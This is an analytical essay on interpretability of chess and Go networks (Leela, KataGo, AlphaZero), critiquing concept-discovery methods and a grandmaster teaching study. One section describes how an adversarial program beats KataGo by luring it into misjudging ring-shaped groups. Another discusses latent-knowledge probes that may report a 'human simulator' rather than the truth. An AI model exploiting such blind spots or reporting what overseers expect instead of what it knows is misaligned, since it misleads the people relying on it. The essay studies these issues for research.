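Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network computes the solution to these puzzles and then doesn't use it. The evidence is good for some puzzles and weak for others. In more than half of the puzzles, the correct move has already lost first place by layer 13. Some of those puzzles may be in the collection only because an early layer happened to favour the right capture.

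### Why the last layers prefer safer moves

Giving up a queen is usually a mistake. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the network has learned general preferences for safe play, which they call *safety priors*, and that these outweigh the solution in the last layers. To look for such preferences, they measured how each layer's policy would change a Stockfish 8 concept c, such as king safety:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · (c(s_m) − c(s))

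Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, s is the current position and s_m is the position after the move. The formula averages the change in the concept over possible moves, weighted by the layer's probabilities. On 10,000 positions from games between engines, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The last layers favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats more than the earlier layers did.

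The researchers then tried *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. They calculated which direction in layer 13 makes the final policy favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations on all 64 squares in the opposite direction. On the general set, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, and lost 129. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped far less.

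This is causal evidence, but it doesn't isolate the proposed cause. Tactical puzzles reward sacrifices by design, so almost any push towards aggressive play might raise the score. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than restore solutions the network had already found.

Another result fits the researchers' explanation better. Steering the network at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king works almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that this early steering recovers, the correct move's probability hardly changes through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain (in log odds) appears only in the final layer. The early steering seems mainly to weaken the final layer's effect on the move. How the network implements these preferences is still unknown.

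Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the training target was at fault, since Leela's policy learned to imitate search results rather than to solve puzzles. When they ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle, it visited the solution more than any other move in 99.4% of them. Had these positions occurred in training, the policy would almost always have received the right answer, so the fault probably lies in how the network generalises.

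### Which layer to trust

Forgotten puzzles are cases of latent knowledge in the strict sense when look-ahead supports the earlier layer's choice, because the network has the answer but its output ranks another move first. They are clearer examples than king safety because the policy is meant to give the best move, whereas Leela has no output for king safety. The final policy still gives the correct move a median probability of 15.9%, but nothing in the output distinguishes that move from other second choices.

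Someone who knows the solution can look back through the layers and find the one that had it, but an outsider needs another way to choose a layer. Always trusting layer 13 would be less accurate than using the final output. In the forgotten and solved collections together, layer 13 is right in about 21,900 of 32,249 puzzles, while the final output is right in 23,601.

A late change in the preferred move isn't a reliable warning of error either. In one of the solved puzzles, layer 12 gives 51.7% to a rook move and only 28.0% to the winning knight sacrifice, but the final output gives the sacrifice 87.6%. To an outsider, this correction looks much like the mistake in the puzzle with the queen on h3, where the last layers also replace the move that layer 12 favoured.

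The outsider therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the policy. In chess, one can play each candidate move on the board and evaluate the result. The network's own value estimate is usually enough, since it favors the position after the solution in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, even though it gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% at the puzzle position itself. Tree search does the same thing more thoroughly. Leela plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a limit of 8 nodes (positions in the search tree) and in 99.1% with a limit of 2,048.

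Many questions have no such test. For these, the outsider could use cases with known answers to learn a rule for when an earlier layer is more reliable than the output, but the rule would have the same weakness as a reporter trained only on easy questions.

Even in chess, the test works only if the evaluation is right. The search used in training missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirms that all 49 solutions win. In most of these puzzles, the value estimate is wrong and treats the position after the solution as lost, so the search spends little time on it.

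### KataGo and the circular group

In Go, an opponent who knows how to provoke an error of this kind can win games by doing so. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go engine that is much stronger than any human player. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and could win even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

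The attack exploits KataGo's misjudgment of whether certain stones can be captured. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates this *cyclic group* as safe and plays elsewhere while it could still save the group, and its evaluation drops only when it is too late. Self-play probably produces few such rings, so the network had little training in judging them.

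One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman engines. In Schut and colleagues' notation, the attack is part of H−M, the knowledge that people have and the machine lacks. Nobody needs a stronger engine to verify this knowledge, because the captured stones come off the board.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a May 2024 version trained this way. A newly trained attacker, which aims for a larger and more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues' attacker had won more often against KataGo without the extra training, so the defence made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. An engine built on a transformer also lost to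 a cyclic attack, which suggests that the design of KataGo's usual network is not the only cause.

### When the engine is wrong

More search recovers the correct move in nearly all the puzzles where Leela's network discards it, but 10 million simulations did not protect KataGo. This is probably because every simulation relies on the same network, which misjudges the ring in position after position until capture is close. A longer search can therefore repeat the original mistake, so a different kind of engine, or a game played to the end, is a better test.

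A truthful reporter, such as Christiano and colleagues' direct translator, might give the correct move on a forgotten puzzle, where the policy ranks that move too low. It may not help with the ring. Unless some part of KataGo's network represents the danger, a direct translator asked "Is this group safe?" would answer "yes", accurately reporting what the network computes even though the group is in danger.

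Measuring learning by agreement with an engine, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters, also rewards students for copying the engine's mistakes. A student who perfectly learned KataGo's judgement of ring-shaped groups would get full marks on such a test but lose the stones in a game. In ordinary positions, agreement is still good evidence of learning, because the engine is right far more often than any person. But people who hope to learn something new have to study the positions where the engine and the experts disagree, and the engine will be wrong in some of them.

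## Finding concepts in AlphaZero that no one had labelled

Probes need labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. Schut and colleagues therefore used AlphaZero's search in place of a human labeller. When the search rates one line of play above another, the network may represent some concept more strongly along the better line. They looked for directions in activation space with this property. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and it fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

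Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps someone solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. The teaching step tests whether a concept helps. To exclude irrelevant information, they prefer vectors with few non-zero entries. Counting non-zero entries is only a rough measure of simplicity, because a simple idea can be spread over many of a layer's numbers. McGrath and colleagues suspected that a similar preference had made their probes miss pawn concepts.

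### Choosing positions and lines

Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero on positions from its games. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions where the two policies ranked different moves first. What the stronger version learned late in training should explain its choice in some of these positions, but in others the two moves may be equally good. McGrath and colleagues' four training runs, for example, produced different preferences about the Berlin defence, none of them clearly wrong.

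The researchers then ran the full tree search on each position. They compared the best rollout in the tree, in which each side plays its best move according to the search, with rollouts that had lower values or fewer visits. They ignored pairs of rollouts with similar values and visit counts, since the choice between those could be arbitrary.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king on f8, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The preferred rollout here starts with the queen move, and a rollout that starts with the rook capture could serve as the inferior one. The method is to find what the network represents more strongly after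 the queen move than after the capture.

### From two lines to one vector

A *static concept*, such as the bishop pair, can be found in a single position. A *dynamic concept* appears over a sequence of positions and gives a reason for a plan. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check their method on known examples, and all the concepts they discovered are dynamic.

Let z_t⁺ be a layer's activation after t moves of the preferred rollout, and z_t⁻ the activation at the same point of the inferior one. The method looks for the vector v that solves

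minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t up to T

T is the length of the rollout. As in McGrath and colleagues' probes, keeping the sum of absolute values ‖v‖₁ small tends to set most entries of v to zero. The condition requires that, at every step, the concept be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the inferior one. If a concept matters only to the player choosing the plan, the researchers compare only every second position.

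Some plans work by keeping something low, such as the danger of losing a piece. Schut and colleagues call this *prophylactic* planning and reverse the inequality for it. The solution to the reversed problem is −v, so the reversal changes how one describes the result more than what the method finds. For example, keeping danger low can also be described as keeping safety high.

Many possible vectors fit a single pair of rollouts, so the researchers add inferior rollouts that follow the preferred line before leaving it. The last departure generally comes five moves before the end, so that enough of each line remains to compare. In a 12-move line, that would be move 7.

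The method requires a concept to be stronger along the preferred line than along the inferior one at every step. This excludes some natural explanations of a plan, because many good plans make something worse before they make it better, as a sacrifice does with material. Suppose a concept has strengths 3, 2 and 6 along the preferred line and 2, 3 and 3 along the inferior one. The preferred line ends with twice as much of the concept, but the method cannot return it because the preferred line has less of it at the second step.

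### The vector of zeros

As printed, the problem can be solved by setting every entry of v to zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so all the conditions hold, and no vector has a smaller norm. The main text of the PNAS article gives no condition that excludes this solution. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention the standard solver cvxpy in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, but no margin or normalisation, even in the appendix. A solver given exactly this problem should return zeros. The researchers obtained vectors that picked out some positions and not others, so their code presumably contained a condition that the formula leaves out.

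The usual remedy is a margin, which requires the preferred line to win each comparison by a fixed amount:

v·(z_t⁺ − z_t⁻) ≥ 1

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that there are two comparisons, with differences (2, 1) and (3, 1). The vector v = (v₁, v₂) must then satisfy

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

3v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

The zero vector now fails both comparisons. The solution with the smallest L1 norm, |v₁| + |v₂|, is (0.5, 0), which gives 1 in the first comparison and 1.5 in the second. The norm must be at least 0.5 because the first comparison requires 2v₁ + v₂ to be at least 1, and 2v₁ + v₂ is never more than twice the norm. Minimising the ordinary length √(v₁² + v₂²) would instead give (0.4, 0.2), which uses both numbers. Minimising the L1 norm puts all the weight on the number that separates the two lines most per unit of weight.

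A margin of 2 would give (1, 0), which points in the same direction, so the size of the margin doesn't matter. But the margin can apply only after the lines have separated. If an inferior rollout leaves the preferred line at move 4, the two lines share their first three positions. The difference between the activations there is zero, and no vector can turn a difference of zero into 1.

The same gap appears in a later adaptation of the method. Lomasov and colleagues looked for vectors that separate positions with a labelled concept from positions without it, and minimised

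L(v) = λ‖v‖₁ + (1/B) Σ ReLU(v·r_i⁻ − v·r_i⁺)

where r_i⁺ and r_i⁻ are activations with and without the concept, B is the number of pairs in a batch, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Neither term can be negative, and the zero vector makes both of them zero, so it is again the best solution. Their vectors nevertheless separated the concepts well. Perhaps the optimiser stopped before it reached zero, or perhaps the code differs from the formula.

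The missing condition doesn't undermine the later tests, which use the vectors that the researchers found. It mainly makes the work harder to repeat. Schut and colleagues have published the positions they used with people, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

### Trying the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts with labels before using it on unknown ones, and they report that it finds high-quality vectors from few examples. For a static concept, they suggest requiring v·z ≥ 0 in each position where the concept is present, where v is the concept vector and z is the layer's activations. This condition is too weak by itself, because if a layer has no negative activations, any vector without negative entries satisfies it in every position, whatever the concept. The labels are informative only if positions with the concept are compared with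 positions without it.

Lomasov and colleagues provide a separate check on a different network. Their adaptation of the method did better than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, on all six of their concepts in standard chess:

| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Pawn advances on the kingside | 84.6% | 77.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 79.6% |
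| Pawn advances on the queenside | 83.3% | 77.0% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 70.6% |

Some of this advantage may come from the scoring. The concept vector is trained to rank the two positions in a pair, whereas logistic regression classifies each position by itself. Ranking is usually easier, so the percentages are comparable only if both methods were tested on the same task.

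The preprint also tests vectors by *amplification*, which works like Sandmann and colleagues' steering of Leela. In the simplest version, a researcher replaces an activation z with z + αv, where α sets the strength, and runs the remaining layers on the result. If v represents control of the centre, for instance, a positive α should make moves that depend on central control more likely.

Amplifying a direction can show that later layers respond to it, which a successful comparison between two lines of play cannot show. Like other edits to activations, amplification needs a control with random vectors of the same length. The results are harder to interpret for an unlabelled concept, because the only prediction available in advance is that AlphaZero's preferred move should become more likely in new positions that exemplify the concept.

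Success with labelled concepts shows that the optimisation can find a direction when the examples share a concept, which the labels guarantee. But when the method compares two rollouts from an unlabelled position, there may be no single concept that separates them.

### Too many vectors fit

Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, but a starting position with a preferred line of 12 moves and eight inferior rollouts gives at most 96 inequalities. With so many more unknowns than conditions, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, even if nothing meaningful separates the lines. At least one solution of minimal norm always has no more non-zero entries than there are inequalities, so a meaningless vector can also look impressively sparse.

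The next step is to find *prototypes*, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one at every step. These could also turn up by chance. If a meaningless vector had an even chance of passing each of 12 independent comparisons, it would pass all of them in one in 4,096 positions, or about 24 in 100,000. But successive positions in a line are very similar, so a vector that passes one comparison will probably pass the next, and chance matches should be far more common.

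A direction could also fail in the opposite way, by roughly following the network's value. Layer 19 is the last layer that the policy and value outputs share, so it must contain information about who is winning. Such a direction would be higher along most preferred lines and would produce plenty of prototypes, but it would only reflect AlphaZero's preference for positions it evaluates as good.

Researchers met the same problem when they looked for knowledge in language models without human labels. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-or-no questions and made two versions of each, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Exactly one version is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. They trained a probe on the model's activations to give the versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that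 minimise

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term rules that out by rewarding confident answers. A margin would serve the same purpose in the chess problem. On average, the resulting probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

This seemed promising for ELK because the training contains no human answers, and therefore no human mistakes for a probe to learn. If a model represents whether a statement is true, that representation should give "yes" and "no" opposite answers, as the formula requires. But so would other features, such as a direction for what most people believe. The formula therefore cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

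In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can produce a probe with a perfect score, as long as the probe reverses its output between the two versions. When they added irrelevant words or a fictional character's opinion to the text, the method often found the words or the opinion instead of the right answer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes could fail on something as simple as negated statements.

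Schut and colleagues have one advantage over Burns and colleagues, because they can use the search to identify the better line, while a truth probe is trained without any comparable signal for which answer is true. A similar ambiguity remains, since many directions can fit the same preferences. In chess, though, a researcher can test what a direction is useful for by teaching another player with its prototypes.

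### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

For this test, the teacher is the fully trained network and the student is an earlier checkpoint, which should play chess competently but lack the concept. To check for that lack, Schut and colleagues measure the *overlap* between the two policies, the share of prototypes for which teacher and student rank the same move first. They choose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2, so the student disagrees with the teacher on more than four out of five prototypes and has plenty to learn. Using a late checkpoint also makes it less likely that the student fails because it lacks basic skill.

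They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training positions x. For each position,

KL(π_teacher, π_student) = Σ_m π_teacher(m) · log(π_teacher(m)/π_student(m))

where m runs over the possible moves. This is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the student gives less probability to the teacher's moves. The student therefore learns from all of the teacher's probabilities, not only its first choice. Afterwards, the researchers measure the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student has not seen.

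Any lessons from a much stronger player might help the student, so as a control, Schut and colleagues taught a second copy of it with random positions from AlphaZero's games, which also contained meaningful plans. They tested both students on both kinds of position. The student taught with prototypes learned the concept positions faster than the control student. In 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

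The student's speed compared with self-play reflects the value of having a teacher as well as the value of the concept. AlphaZero had to discover good moves during those steps, while the student could copy them from a finished network. The comparison between the two students is fairer because both copied from the same teacher.

But the student taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions. A narrow concept should help mainly where it applies, so this broader improvement suggests that the prototypes are unusually instructive in general, perhaps because the selection favours positions with a clear difference between good and bad plans. Schut and colleagues write that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but their curves compare prototypes with random positions. To isolate the concept, one could teach the student with prototypes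 selected by a random vector, or teach it one discovered concept and test it on another. A genuine concept should help much more on its own positions than on those of other concepts.

This control should at least remove a vector that only tracks the value. Such a vector's prototypes would include almost any position with a meaningful plan, so teaching with them would be much like teaching with random positions.

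The researchers test the student on new positions, so memorising the training positions is not enough. A random split gives less protection against memorisation if several prototypes come from one game, since positions a few moves apart may call for nearly the same plan. Keeping all positions from one game in the same set would solve this.

The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues report this figure together with the rule for choosing the student, so it is unclear how many vectors failed because the student didn't improve and how many because the rule found no suitable student. Either way, most of the vectors from the optimisation were not useful concepts by the researchers' own standard.

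The learning curves in the article use the checkpoint from 16,000 training steps as the student. At that stage, McGrath and colleagues' network still evaluated material crudely. If this network developed at a similar pace, a grandmaster could have taught the student a great deal too. The test can show that a concept is useful to a network that lacks it, but people may already know most of what such a network lacks.

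### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human games

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They passed 17,184 positions from each set through AlphaZero's network and stacked the activations in a table Z, with one row per position and one column per number in the layer. The *rank* of the table is the number of independent directions the activations span. For example, if the third column were always the sum of the first two, it would not add to the rank.

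| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy, they span 227 more. The researchers treated the number of directions, or rank, as an informal indication of the number of concepts, and they searched these two layers.

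They considered whether AlphaZero's games might contain more varied positions than human games, and rejected this because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero. But input rank is a poor guide to variety. Suppose a position has two features, each either 0 or 1, and a layer computes both features and their product. One set of games contains the positions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains these two and (1, 1). The input has rank 2 in both sets. The layer's outputs for the first set are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2. The second set adds (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank to 3. The extra direction comes entirely from a new combination of familiar features. Such a direction might reflect an idea that human players lack, or just an arrangement of pieces that rarely occurs in their games.

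Each set of games may span directions that the other doesn't, so a larger rank also doesn't mean that AlphaZero's games cover everything in the human ones. In principle, 17,184 positions are enough to reach the maximum rank, but both ranks at layer 19 are only about half of it, so adding more games could still increase them. The table gives one figure for each set and doesn't show how much the figures would vary with a different sample of games.

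### The novelty score

The last filter looks at individual vectors. Schut and colleagues find a list of basis directions for each set of games and measure how well the first k directions can rebuild a concept vector v. The score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's:

novelty(v, k) = min_β ‖v − Σ β_i h_i‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i a_i‖²

The h_i are directions from human games, the a_i are directions from AlphaZero's games, and both sums run from 1 to k. The coefficients β_i and γ_i minimise each error. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the vector better than human games do. The researchers use the same k for both sets because otherwise the set with the higher rank would have an advantage. They keep a vector only if its score is positive for every k they try.

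The directions come from the *singular value decomposition*, which writes the table of activations as

Z = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V, called the *right singular vectors*, are perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space, listed in order of how strongly the activations extend along them. The article names the columns of U as the basis instead. With one row per position, a column of U has 17,184 entries, one for each position, while a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384, the same number as a column of V. The article's notation would be correct if the table had positions as columns, so the mistake is probably in the description rather than the calculation.

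Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the smallest possible error with the human directions is ‖v‖² − Σ(v·h_i)². The same holds for AlphaZero's directions, so ‖v‖² cancels and the score becomes

novelty(v, k) = Σ (v·a_i)² − Σ (v·h_i)²

Suppose activations have three numbers, human games vary mostly in the first two, and AlphaZero's games vary mostly in the first and third. For v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and k = 2, the human directions capture 0.6² = 0.36 of the vector and AlphaZero's capture 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the score is the difference, 0.64.

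The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teaching stage. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching stage, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

### New to human games or new to people

Under the simplified formula, a vector can have a high score even if it is present in human games. It only has to line up better with the most prominent directions in AlphaZero's games than with those in human games. If an idea affects one position in ten in AlphaZero's games and one in a hundred in human games, its direction will probably appear much earlier in AlphaZero's list, and the score may be positive even though grandmasters use the idea every year.

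People also know things that seldom appear in their games. Grandmasters usually resign when they are clearly lost, so recorded games contain few of the elementary endings that every strong player can win easily. Schut and colleagues mention that AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones. A direction active in those endings could receive a high novelty score even though a good club player understands it completely.

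The score can also be wrong in the other direction. Both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the activations for human games contain AlphaZero's representation of the positions rather than the players' understanding of them. Two grandmasters may reach a position and both miss the best plan. If the network represents the idea behind that plan, the idea counts as part of the human games. The filter could then reject an idea that the players didn't recognise, which is the kind of knowledge it is meant to find.

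The test is also biased towards accepting vectors, because the method finds them in positions from AlphaZero's games. Even vectors for ordinary concepts would probably fit the main directions of those games somewhat better than those of human games. A useful check would be to extract vectors for well-known concepts from AlphaZero's games and count how many pass. If most did, the loss of only 27.1% at this stage would be weak evidence that the remaining vectors are new. Vectors extracted from human games would provide a second control, since most of them should fail.

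Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's games encode features that human games do not. The ranks support a modest version of this claim, that the two sets of games produce somewhat different activations. Whether M−H contains the discovered concepts depends on what people understand, so the researchers needed human players to test it.

### What the vectors mean

Even a useful and novel vector comes without a name. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen move to c1 only roughly, as dynamic manoeuvres of pieces across the board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. Another concept includes both the bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice and a position in which White gives up a pawn in front of its own king, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what these positions have in common.

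To learn more about this second concept, Schut and colleagues drew a graph connecting discovered concepts with known ones. The weight of a connection depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept had a positive connection to Stockfish's score for White's space and a negative connection from it. They suggest that the plan gains space, and that this is easier when White starts with little. The concept also had positive connections to and from recapturing, which they link to plans that win material back later.

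These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing the graph, and other combinations of signs would also be easy to explain. If the space connection had been positive in both directions, they could have said that the plan uses an existing advantage in space to gain more. Testing predictions on new positions would give better evidence. If the space explanation is right, the concept should appear more often where White is short of space, and White should usually have gained space by the end of AlphaZero's preferred line.

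The connections to space and recapturing also make the concept look less alien. Schut and colleagues accept this, and argue that a concept can still meet their definition of superhuman knowledge if it is new in how it combines familiar ideas and in the positions where it applies them. They also point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble existing ones, because the words already have meanings. They therefore taught people without descriptions, using the prototypes as chess puzzles with AlphaZero's continuation as the answer.

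## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

The concepts that passed both filters had helped an early checkpoint of AlphaZero, which was much weaker at chess than a grandmaster. To test whether people could learn from them too, Schut and colleagues worked with four elite players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have won world titles, though Hou's was the women's title, Vachier-Lagrave's was in blitz (very fast chess), and Gukesh won his in December 2024, after the experiment. Kramnik had also studied AlphaZero's development for McGrath and colleagues, so he must have been familiar with its style. The published results don't show which player got which score.

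Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn something from M−H. A weaker player might improve by learning what grandmasters already know. The paper also refers to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not alone. Schut and colleagues thought AlphaZero's concepts might fall within that range for players this strong.

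### Puzzles without labels

The experiment had three phases:

- In Phase 1, the grandmasters tried to find the best move in a set of prototypes, without help.
- In Phase 2, they saw the same positions again, this time with the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred.
- In Phase 3, they solved new positions that exemplified the same concepts.

In every phase, they also wrote a summary of their thinking. Chance decided which puzzles went into Phase 1 and which into Phase 3.

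Each concept had four puzzles in Phase 1 and four in Phase 3. Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four. No two players shared a concept, so there were 13 in all. The article gives the total as 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this seems to count the Phase 1 puzzles again in Phase 2. If so, each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

The players worked at home. According to the study's preprint, Schut and colleagues allowed them two hours for Phase 1, one for Phase 2 and two for Phase 3. That comes to seven and a half to ten minutes per puzzle in Phases 1 and 3, but only four or five minutes to study each of AlphaZero's solutions in Phase 2.

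The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept, and the puzzles weren't labeled by concept. This avoided the risk of teaching them a bad explanation. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles, but a student given a set on piece sacrifices usually knows the theme or quickly notices it. The grandmasters had to find the themes themselves, from four examples of each.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint adds that the right move counted as wrong if the reasoning was wrong. This made a lucky guess less likely to score, but it required somebody to judge the players' reasoning.

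### Scores before and after

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved. Schut and colleagues don't give totals, but the scores add up to 13 of 52 (25%) in Phase 1 and 24 of 51 (47%) in Phase 3. The fourth player's Phase 3 score, 7 of 15, may be a misprint for 7 of 16, which better fits both the 6-percentage-point improvement given in the article and the final score of 44% given in the preprint. With that correction, the Phase 3 total would be 24 of 52 (46%).

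Almost half of the overall gain comes from the first player, who solved no puzzles in Phase 1. After being taught, the players still missed more than half of the puzzles.

The score rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary by chance if they repeated the experiment. The gain is about seven times the standard error, so luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

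The printed standard error seems too small, though, as a calculation that is not in the article shows. Let d be the change in the number of puzzles solved for one concept. The 13 values of d are whole numbers that add up to 24 − 13 = 11, which agrees with the reported average, since 11/13 = 0.85. Eight of them are at least 1, three are 0 and two are at most −1. The values that meet these conditions with the least variation are five 2s, three 1s, three 0s and two −1s. Their squares add up to 25, so the usual formula gives

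SE = √[(Σd² − (Σd)²/13) / (13 × 12)] = √[(25 − 121/13) / 156] ≈ 0.32

Any other set of values would give a larger result. The article's main text does not explain the 0.12 figure. Leaving out the final square root would give 0.10 for these values and about 0.12 for slightly more varied ones. That may be what happened, but this is only a guess.

With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, compared with 0.6 to 1.1 using the printed standard error. The gain is still statistically significant by the usual standard, but by a much smaller margin.

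Even this calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four players. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Four puzzles per concept is also a very small test. Someone who solves a quarter of such puzzles and learns nothing between the phases will still do better on about a third of the concepts and worse on another third, which is four or five of the 13 in each direction. The players did better than that, with scores rising on eight concepts and falling on two, and luck alone would produce at least eight rises among ten changes about one time in 18.

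Schut and colleagues accept that the sample is small and call the study only a proof of concept. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the rise in scores, but it is harder to tell whether the players had learned the concepts.

### A concept that one player seemed to learn

The bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice was one of the Phase 1 puzzles. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster put the bishop on e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead. Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

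AlphaZero's bishop therefore ends up on the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side has made one extra move, so it is Black's turn in both positions. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

A few moves later, this difference decides whether White's plan works. White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 takes that bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is weak enough to justify the queen sacrifice.

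In the other published example of this concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed this move too, and afterwards explained that it stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the later pawn advance, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of the four in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that people can learn the concept. But a player who had learned nothing and had a one-in-four chance on each puzzle would solve at least two of the four about 26% of the time. The explanation of the queen move is better evidence of understanding, though it covers only one position, and the player had already seen the solution.

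### A concept that a player did not learn

The preprint also describes a failure. In Phase 1, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move 33.g4 (White's pawn to g4 on move 33). In Phase 3, after studying AlphaZero's solutions, the player missed 18.a4 in another puzzle for the same concept.

The columns of a chessboard run from a to h, starting at White's left, so these pawns are on opposite sides of the board. Neither move captures anything, and the benefit may appear only many moves later. Pawns can never move backwards, so neither advance can be undone. Remembering the first example as "advance the pawn on the right" would not help a player with the second. To recognise the second move, the player would have to know what the two advances are meant to achieve and why both positions call for it.

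The second puzzle may also have been harder. Schut and colleagues mention differences in difficulty as one possible influence on the scores, along with overthinking and some concepts being harder to teach than others. One puzzle before the teaching and one after it are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Learning what kind of answer to give

The grandmasters may have improved through *priming*, without learning any particular concept. After Phase 1, they saw 12 or 16 solutions, many of them moves that a strong human player would normally reject. They could have concluded that the natural move was usually wrong and started looking for stranger ones.

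Suppose a player always considers two moves, a natural one and AlphaZero's, and chooses AlphaZero's 25% of the time in Phase 1. By Phase 3, the player has seen that strange moves are often right in these puzzles and chooses AlphaZero's move 47% of the time. That change alone would reproduce the overall result exactly, even though the player understands the positions no better than before.

The preprint contains some evidence for this possibility. Schut and colleagues observed that in Phase 3 the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. They had misjudged the move in those puzzles, and being more willing to trust such moves would have raised their scores.

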